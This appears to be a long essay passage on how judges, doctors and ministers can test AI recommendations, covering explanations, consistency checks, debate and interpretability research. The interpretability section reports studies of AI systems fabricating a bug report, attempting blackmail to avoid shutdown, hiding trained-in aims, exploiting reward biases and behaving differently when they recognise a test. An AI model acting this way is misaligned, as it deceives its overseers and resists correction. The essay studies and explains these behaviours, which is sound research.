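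This suggests measuring how much decisions could improve before testing any explanation. The researchers first compare the best possible decisions using the file with the best single policy for everyone. In a simplified biopsy decision, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Using hospital records, they estimate that perfect use of the file would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score a doctor would get by making the same decision for every patient. They then work out how much of that gain people already achieve unaided, and the remainder is the most an explanation could add.

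Guo and colleagues applied the method to the fake hotel reviews and the review data from Bansal and colleagues. People were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so they had much room to improve. Heat maps raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. But highlighting words at random also raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on the content of the explanation.

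For the beer and book reviews, the explanations gave people almost no information beyond what they had already used, and their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. If this account is right, Bansal's participants gained little because they could already read the reviews themselves, and a small pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict the result.

Guo and colleagues argue that information can also help indirectly, by prompting people to use what they know. For example, a doctor who is warned that a model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient may give more weight to her own examination, even though the warning doesn't verify any diagnosis.

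In an experiment by the economist Alex Chan, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They could pay for an explanation that would reveal whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional certificate, which was a good reason to discount the label if the gap had driven it. The explanation would therefore have helped them decide whether to discount the label, although it would not have verified that the borrower would repay.

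The explanation became more useful after participants learned about the certificate, but they mostly missed this and offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Their offers rose only when someone guided them through the logic, and then by 23.7%. So explanations can help even when they don't make an answer verifiable, but people may need to be taught to recognize when an explanation is useful.

The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Fok and Weld ask when people and AI together outperform either alone, while Guo and colleagues ask when an explanation improves a person's decisions at all. The hotel-review study fits both views, since its participants improved but still did worse than the AI. Guo and colleagues seem right that verification isn't strictly necessary. But their framework shows how much an explanation could help, and a meta-analysis they cite of 370 results on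 AI-assisted decisions found that explanations made no significant improvement. For now, the best-supported reason to expect an explanation to help is that it lets people check the answer.

### Can readers spot errors in written reasoning?

Explanations ought to help in mathematics, because a reader can check each step. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition problems and asked whether each was correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. The students clearly didn't gain much from the justifications, but the result doesn't show that justifications do harm.

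They may have needed little help, since they could solve most of the problems themselves. Language models acting as readers, which had to judge without reasoning first, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. This fits Guo's view that explanations are most useful to people who would otherwise miss information available to them. However, readers who need that help are also less able to notice when it misleads them.

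Most of the study used language models as readers, after a check that their judgements agreed reasonably well with the students'. The study's measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to cases the reader would have judged correctly without the justification and cases the reader would have judged incorrectly. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only 50% on this measure.

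By this standard, the most accurate of the seven models tested tended to write some of the least useful justifications, and they fell short mainly when their answers were wrong. Training models to produce responses people prefer may be part of the cause. On school arithmetic problems, when one small model gave a wrong answer that had fooled readers on its own, its justification let them catch the error 71.7% of the time before this training and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more polished writing removes cues that would reveal a mistake.

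Changing the text's style or adding words about the model's confidence did not help, but new information did. For mathematics, the researchers compared the justification with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they conflicted. For factual questions, they added results from an outside fact-check. A doctor deciding whether to trust a written diagnosis may learn more from additional facts than from a clearer account of the facts already given.

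### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A justification can also be sound and still not be the reason for the advice. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote reasoning that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic similarly reported that models trained to reason at length before answering often used a hint planted in the question without acknowledging it. The triangle problem from Barez and colleagues, in which a false statement determines the answer but not the written steps, belongs to the same line of research.

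Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to the quality of a decision. If a highlighted path leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. Similarly, an argument for pneumonia that the doctor can confirm with a test would help her patient even if the system had reached its diagnosis another way.

For a commitment about how people may be treated, though, the faithfulness of an explanation can matter more than anything else. If an assistant recommended detention because of the defendant's age, the judge would break her promise by following the recommendation, even if she had checked and accepted every word of the assistant's argument. She could learn the real reason only from a faithful explanation.

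Afroogh and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can ever meet this need. Such explanations usually describe an opaque model with a simpler one. They argue that if the simpler model matched the opaque one completely, people could understand the opaque model and wouldn't need an explanation. They conclude that the explanation must be unfaithful, or that nobody knows whether it is faithful. This is a good reason not to expect a complete account, but the judge only needs to know whether age changed the result. A partial explanation could be right about that, although she would need to test the system or look inside it to be sure.

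### Choosing not to know

An explanation can expose a broken commitment only if someone reads it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied whether people choose to see explanations, using real loans from a private American lender. Online participants acted as loan officers and divided a $10,000 interest-free loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the ratings and, in many versions of the study, whether to see an explanation of them.

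Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. Others earned a dollar if the loan was repaid, which aligned their incentives with the lender's. About 80% of all participants looked at the risk ratings, but only about 45% looked at the explanations when they had the chance.

Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than other participants to ask for the rating, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem. They avoided it most when they knew it could involve race and gender. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. Impatience and a dislike of extra reading are therefore unlikely explanations, since they should have affected both versions equally.

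Participants had something to lose by looking at the explanations. When explanations showed that race and gender had contributed to a borrower's higher predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy did not explain this change. They seem to have objected to the basis for the prediction while still believing it, as employees did in Ghasemaghaei's hiring study when the software went against the firm's policy.

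The stakes were small, and the participants were not professional lenders, who have training and answer to supervisors and anti-discrimination law. These could make a real loan officer more willing to look at the explanations, or more anxious to avoid a record of having looked. The experiment also made discrimination unusually easy to see. If a lender's model used postcodes in place of race, its staff could see every explanation and still not discover the problem.

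A loan officer committed to treating borrowers fairly can miss a conflict with that commitment if she doesn't open the explanation. Chan's loan officers could have opened it with a click, so they had less of an excuse than Karlan's doctor, who had no way of learning that she was treating an unconscious woman against her wishes. When other participants could penalise loan officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation, they took 13.3% of the officers' earnings on average. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the rating.

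## How can a recommendation be tested when no explanation is given?

A juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other has a problem like the bail judge's. She cannot follow the science, so she has to assess the witnesses. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have about rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

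Judging expertise from arguments works poorly for AI. A novice usually can't assess an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks a novice can learn something by watching two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He warns that quickness and polish are weaker signs, because a witness can be coached to show both. A language model is quick and polished on almost any subject, so these qualities are little help in telling which subjects it knows.

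Checking for conflicts of interest works better with AI, as long as the decision-maker looks at the seller's interests rather than at the software. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A court should similarly prefer an outside validation of its bail tool to the vendor's own. Such validations are also the closest thing software has to credentials.

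Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. Even someone who could not judge the expert's claims when they were made can check many of them later. Only a specialist can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a doctor who has no idea why an AI system diagnosed pneumonia can still learn from a lab test two days later whether it was right.

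*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing experts from the outside reliably gives novices better-justified judgements. That doubt may be justified for jurors, who see each witness only briefly. But a court that owns a bail tool can run the same case through it a hundred times, changing one detail each time to see whether the recommendation changes, which would be impractical with a human expert.

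### Counting past disagreements

The most useful record covers cases where the decision-maker and the system disagreed, because overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to them. Suppose a hospital logs every case in which a doctor and an AI system gave different diagnoses and later tests confirmed one of the two. After a year, the system was right in 28 of the 40 logged cases, or 70%.

With only 40 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82% (the 95% interval). All of that range is above half, so the log is decent evidence that the system is right more often than the doctor when they disagree, but it doesn't show whether its advantage is slight or large.

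The doctor also needs to know how often the system is right about patients like the one in front of her. If ten of the 40 were over 75 and the system was right about five of those, the interval runs from 24% to 76%, so she learns almost nothing about its accuracy for a 78-year-old. Narrowing the overall interval to about five points either side of 70% would take about 320 disagreements. If she and the system disagree about one patient in four, she would need nearly 1,300 patients, and a software update could make the old log irrelevant.

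Someone has to keep this log deliberately, because doctors can't rely on their impressions. The physicians who saw 60 outcomes of an invented treatment still misjudged it. Doctors also have to write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's, or many of the disagreements will never be recorded.

If the system gives probabilities, the hospital or court can also check its calibration. A bail tool is calibrated if about 35% of the defendants it scores at 35% do harm, and likewise for other scores. The judge needs this because her 50% threshold only makes sense if the scores are true probabilities. But a calibrated tool can still be useless. If 20% of all defendants do harm, a tool that scored everyone at 20% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the judge tell which defendants are more likely to do harm.

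A tool can also be calibrated on average but wrong about the group she cares about. Suppose it gives 100 young and 100 older defendants a 35% risk of doing harm, and 45 of the young and 25 of the older ones do. The combined rate is 35%, but the score is ten points too low for the young defendants and ten points too high for the older ones.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail records never show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are known. The hospital's log mostly avoids this problem.

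Suppose the tool gives each of 100 defendants a 35% chance of doing harm if released. The judge releases the 60 who seem safest to her, and 12 of them, or 20%, do harm. The tool may exaggerate the danger, or the judge may have chosen well. If 23 of the 40 people she jailed would also have done harm, the total is 35 in 100 and the tool was right. The court's records can't settle which explanation is correct, because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

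The records still put the true rate between 12%, if none of the 40 would have done harm, and 52%, if all of them would have. A more lenient colleague's records can narrow that range. If the court assigns cases at random and she releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 28 of those 90 do harm, the true rate among her defendants is between 28% and 38%.

Selective labels also distort a log of disagreements. The judge learns outcomes only for the people she released against the tool's advice, so she can use her log to check whether she was too lenient, but not whether she was too harsh. Medicine has a milder version of the problem, since a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it.

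### Checks that need no right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose finding a model's mistakes without knowing any outcomes, by looking for pairs of answers that cannot both be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

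The bail judge could use several such checks. Rewording the police report without changing its meaning should leave the advice the same. If she asks separately for the probability that the defendant will do harm and the probability that he won't, the two should add up to 100%. Adding a felony to his record should not make the tool more likely to recommend releasing him.

Fluri and colleagues ran this last check on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, using the records of 1,560 real suspects. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The stronger GPT-4 also failed checks when it forecast events. Its answers were inconsistent by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of reversed questions and 12.5% of reworded ones. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the checks work on any model.

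How many mistakes testers find depends heavily on how hard they look. The researchers also tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Its prediction seldom changed when they reworded a randomly chosen fact, but half of its predictions of no violation flipped when they reworded the fact it relied on most. A system that passes a few casual checks may still fail badly, and Fluri and colleagues stress that finding no mistakes doesn't show there are none.

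Some apparent failures are false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used this approach in about 560,000 tests of three models, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). When the researchers examined 937 of the flagged failures by hand, only about 60% were real. A judge who finds an inconsistency should therefore first check that her reworded file still means the same thing as the original.

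Consistency seems to go with accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared various models' scores on ten kinds of consistency check with how accurately the models forecast real events. Scores on some checks correlated with accuracy at over 0.9, while scores on others had little relation to it. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, it did no better on other checks and its forecasts were no more accurate. A court should therefore choose checks that the vendor has not tuned the product to pass.

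People are inconsistent too. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice, and their two assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. In the paper's own experiment, 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some then reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people, and their estimates became more accurate and more alike than those of people who reviewed apartments one at a time. The method doesn't require knowing the true prices, but it draws people towards the majority, so it would suit the bail judge poorly if her promise sets her apart from her colleagues.

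Most of this work grades whole systems, but Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, grade a single recommendation between two options. They repeat the question, reword it, make it more specific, and then move it to a related setting. A recommendation gets the lowest grade if it changes when they merely repeat or reword the question, and the highest if it stays the same through every step. For all seven models compared, independent people tended to agree more with one another on questions where the model's advice earned a higher grade. The link was statistically significant for six of the models.

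Testing whether advice is stable is useful when no right answer is available, but stable advice can still be bad. For example, a bail assistant that always treated youth as a sign of danger could pass every step of the test.

### A commitment test

The judge wants to know whether the 19-year-old's age produced the advice, which is a narrower question than whether the system is reliable. Changing his age and running the file again can answer much of her question, even if nobody can trace the calculation. Audit studies of hiring use the same method, changing the names on résumés.

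The commitment test extends this idea to the promise itself. It is the author's own construction, not a published method, and its error rates are unknown. Vardi and Sedoc's grading is a close relative, but it measures how widely a recommendation holds, not whether it fits a particular promise. With a language-model assistant, the judge or her clerk would ask for both a probability of harm and a recommendation, and would run each version of the file about 20 times:

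1. Run the file as it stands, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
2. Change the defendant's age to 40, along with details that give his age away, such as a mention of school.
3. Restore his age and add the judge's promise about defendants under 21.
4. Replace the promise with an irrelevant one, such as a promise to start hearings on time.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

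| Version of the file | Average probability of harm | "Detain" in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 35% | 18 |
| Age changed to 40 | 14% | 2 |
| Age 19, promise stated | 35% | 3 |
| Age 19, irrelevant promise stated | 34% | 17 |

The defendant's age changed the recommendation to "detain", so the recommendation is not the evidence of clear danger that the judge promised to require. Adding the irrelevant promise changed almost nothing, so the assistant was not just reacting to an extra sentence.

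The probability column matters as much as the recommendations. The judge's promise is about how much risk justifies jail, so telling the assistant about it should change the advice but not the prediction. If the predicted risk fell to 15% when the assistant was told of her promise, it would be adjusting the prediction to match her wishes, and she should distrust both figures.

An assistant may also follow whatever commitment it is given. The judge could test this by giving it a commitment she rejects, such as detaining young defendants more readily. If the assistant follows that one just as closely, its earlier compliance shows only that it follows instructions. That might be all she needs, but it isn't evidence that her own commitment is a good one.

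The test can miss the influence of youth, because advice that stays the same when the age changes may still depend on other details that indicate it. Changing all of those details too would make the file describe a different person. But if only the age changes, a 40-year-old with a teenager's history may be so unusual that the assistant reacts to that. A fixed scoring tool cannot take a promise as input, so only the age can be changed when testing it.

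### Second opinions from other models

The judge could also run the file through other models. Two equally accurate models can give different verdicts on the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If each model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients, the two may make the same 100 mistakes or entirely different ones. If the mistakes are entirely different, the models disagree about 200 patients, and accuracy is no reason to prefer either model.

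*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patients across several medical tasks. Models with more capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. Some patients received conflicting predictions much more often than others, so a hospital could use the conflicts to identify the cases that most need a doctor's attention.

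Someone who was denied a loan or jailed may then ask why the lender or court used that model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes Black, Raghavan and Solon, who call this problem a "crisis of justifiability". If several equally accurate models disagree about the 19-year-old, the recommendation to jail him depends on which product the county happened to buy. A judge who has promised to detain young people only when the danger is clear could reasonably say that it isn't clear when the models disagree.

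When the models agree, the judge has to allow for the errors that AI models share. Goldman uses probabilities to show that a second adviser's agreement is evidence only if that adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose one model flags a defendant as dangerous and a second model agrees. If the second model agrees with 90% of the first one's correct flags and 90% of its mistaken ones, its agreement adds no evidence. If it agreed with only 45% of the mistaken flags, its agreement would double the odds that this flag is correct.

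Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. There may well be exceptions to the principle. For example, a copy of a model could carry some information if its maker had tested many models and copied the best. But a judge who doesn't know how two products are related has little reason to count them as two opinions.

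Developers can also use disagreements between models to improve them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested a procedure by Roth and Tolbert that corrects two models where they conflict until they give nearly the same predictions, in theory without making either less accurate. Defendants would receive fewer arbitrary verdicts, but decision-makers could no longer use one model to check the other, because the procedure makes them agree.

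### Two systems and a human judge

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope an informed opponent will expose false claims that the person would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it was right and the judge was initially wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 74.7% of the time. When it was wrong and the judge was initially right, the judge kept the correct answer only 49.3%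 of the time.

The latest experiment used stronger debaters and less familiar questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser.

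Debate corrected many mistakes, but it left people not much more accurate than chance. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, which gives the 57.6% a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%. The debate group also started ten points behind the other group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to the average. The earlier study found a larger gap between the two methods, so it is better evidence that debate works better than a single adviser.

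Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, groups were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confident answers were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

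Replacing the human judge with a model is riskier. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Unequal advocates are another risk. The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* describes experiments by Suttle and Lillis in which AI models argued real appeal cases before an AI judge. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, and over 90% in the most lopsided pairings. A court using debates would therefore want equally capable systems on both sides.

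Testing a recommendation might not require a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems with checkable answers. Debate helped when the critic was better at the task than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If people respond similarly, which the study didn't test, the bail judge could ask a second system for its best objection to "detain" and then check whether the objection is true.

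### Where testing runs out

A bail hearing may last only a few minutes, so the county would have to do most of this testing in advance. Even simple checks can lead to a sound recommendation being rejected. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements to test an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule breaks 5% of its requirements. One check would find a violation 5% of the time, and 45 checks would find at least one about 90% of the time. But if the organiser misreads 2% of the entries and rejects the schedule at the first apparent failure, a perfect schedule would pass all 45 checks only 40% of the time.

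Any test small enough to be practical can miss rare disasters. A hospital that has followed a system's advice for 300 patients without a fatal mistake can't rule out a rate of one death in 100.

A language model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Real past cases, submitted one at a time through the usual interface, look less like a test than tidy invented ones, but the model may still behave differently in actual use.

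Finally, some disagreements have no right answer, so a test can't settle them. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims that are definitely true or false, such as "he will be arrested within six months." The claim "he should be detained" may not qualify. If the bail tool had been right in 39 of its last 40 disagreements with the judge about who would do harm, she could reasonably accept the 35% figure for the 19-year-old, but she would have no reason to give up her 50% threshold.

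## Can the reasons be read from inside the model?

The commitment test can miss the influence of the 19-year-old's youth if other details in his file reveal his age. Someone with a full copy of the assistant could also examine what it computes between reading the file and recommending detention.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, and the last layer determines the next word. The numbers in between are the model's activations. A computer can record all of them, but they have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they stand for.

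### Finding a concept and showing that it matters

A probe is a small program trained to detect one concept in the activations. To build one for youth, a researcher would run the assistant on many files about young defendants and many about older ones, then train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe would then indicate which set the activations from a new file resemble.

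Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It learns a large set of patterns, called features, and represents any set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then name each feature after the text that activates it most strongly. They might find one that responds to mentions of school, for example, even though nobody had thought to check for it. These names are interpretations and can be wrong.

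Neither method would tell the judge whether the defendant's age affected the advice. An assistant that has read "19" can usually repeat it later, so his age is probably somewhere in the activations even if the assistant didn't use it to make the recommendation. To find out, a researcher has to change only the activations that represent the defendant's age and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that edit caused the change, because everything else was kept the same.

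In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model passages in languages that the text never named. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in a readout of the model's activations during all four tasks they tested. The researchers then replaced the activation pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model now said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted in the middle.

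Someone who had only read the activations would have concluded that the pattern mattered in all four tasks, but it mattered in only two. In the other two, the model kept writing Spanish, so it must have used some other representation of the passage's language. An intervention that changes nothing therefore rules out only the pattern it tested, and the model may still be using the concept in another form.

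Interventions can also reveal a step that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8 without mentioning spiders. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations, it answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70% in the other two.

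### Comparing the stated reasons with the activations

In these experiments, the researchers read the model's activations with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. When applied to a new text, the lens ranks words by how strongly the activations incline the model to say them, including words it never says.

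In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. The lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model is still reading the sentence. When the dose is 1,000 mg, it shows "safe". A doctor with this readout could see how a system had assessed a dose before it wrote any advice.

The lens sometimes shows things that the model's text leaves out or contradicts. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for and decided to plant a fake one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens readout as the model wrote "add", before its text mentioned deception.

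In another experiment, closer to advice about values, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the forced option. Someone who read only the argument would have seen no sign of the conflict.

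Suppose the bail assistant's written reasons mention only the charge and the earlier arrest, while the lens shows "young" just before the word "detain". The judge would have grounds to suspect that the written reasons are incomplete, but no proof. The lens lists single words without showing how they relate. "Young" and "danger" could appear together because the assistant treats young defendants as dangerous, or because the man the defendant fought was also young. A researcher would have to replace "young" and see whether the advice changed.

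If "young" didn't appear, the judge would learn even less. When the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no number appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when a question required the count. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine computations can bypass the representations that the lens detects. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these computations to the brain activity that controls breathing and posture without a person noticing. An assistant trained on thousands of past bail rulings might learn to count youth against defendants in the same routine way. The researchers do not claim that watching the readout would catch every harmful plan.

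Access to the activations does help with one weakness of outside tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In an invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never tried in 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. When the researchers removed such concepts from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. A court that had tested only the unaltered model would not have discovered this dependence.

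### Searching for an aim that the model hides

The judge at least knows which concept to look for. A minister who uses an AI system for policy advice might worry about a leaning that nobody has thought of. In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise to test whether investigators could discover one. Its researchers taught a model that the systems used to score its answers had certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without being told about this aim discovered it.

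Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew the aim, so they could pick out those two words from a list that also contained "chat", "bot" and "assistant".

*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to admit to it. In one kind, the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

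The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the activations. With this tool, a second model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them as plain documents, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the most effective training against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. With one tool, which altered the activations to make a model more honest, overall success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

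Features did help with models biased against AI regulation. When the agent could only talk to one such model, it identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also see features, several of which concerned regulation and government, it asked about AI policy and identified the bias in 8 of 16. But two tools that worked from outside the model each found the bias in 15 of 16.

A human expert or a stronger agent might do better with the same tools, since this agent often had the right evidence and misread it. But the design also made the task easier, because the agent knew that each model was hiding something. A real investigator with ten guesses would also still have to work out which one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than behaviour that emerges gradually.

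A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. On the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded only 22% of the time, averaged across tools. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her policy assistant has a hidden leaning of this kind. If an investigation would detect the leaning 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers her estimate only to 8%.

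### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In chess, researchers have gone further and tried to teach people concepts found inside a model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its activations, although it was not trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack.

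AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for patterns that were stronger along the line it chose than along lines it rejected. They then tested whether examples of each pattern could teach an earlier, weaker version of the program to find the right moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. A novelty test, which compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original patterns.

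Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
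| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage.

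The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the result a proof of concept.

The players learned the concepts from examples alone, and the researchers say that their own descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully. The grandmasters gained something closer to a skill than to a reason they could state. That is enough for a player, who doesn't have to justify a move to anyone, but not for a judge, who has to explain why she is jailing someone.

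Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Centuries of play have left a good record of what people already know, and ratings show how much stronger the program is. AlphaZero was built to win and the player wants to win, so the player has no commitment that its advice could breach. The players who studied its ideas were among the best in the world. A bail tool, by contrast, may contain little hidden knowledge to learn from, since even Stevenson and Doleac's own model predicted reoffending only weakly.

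Some medical tasks are more like chess. If a system reads scans better than radiologists do and later tests confirm its diagnoses, doctors could perhaps learn from its examples in the same way.

### What a judge, doctor or minister can use now

Methods that use activations require a copy of the model, but a customer who uses it through a vendor's website gets only its answers. Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's own models. Outsiders can do similar work on open models, whose developers publish the parameters. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on one of them. A county that wanted to examine its bail assistant would therefore need an open model or the vendor's cooperation.

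The main obstacle is working out which findings are real, which takes specialists and more time than a bail hearing allows. Computing time is a smaller problem. Once someone has prepared the lens for a model, each readout takes one extra calculation per layer, so a court could produce one for every file. Automated investigations can also be run in large numbers, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000.

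An audit of the whole model also doesn't settle an individual case. Even if it showed that the assistant generally counts youth against defendants, the assistant might still have recommended detaining this one because of the fight, without considering his age. A doctor whose system tends to diagnose heart failure in elderly patients has the same difficulty with the 78-year-old who can't breathe. Both cases need an intervention on the file in question.

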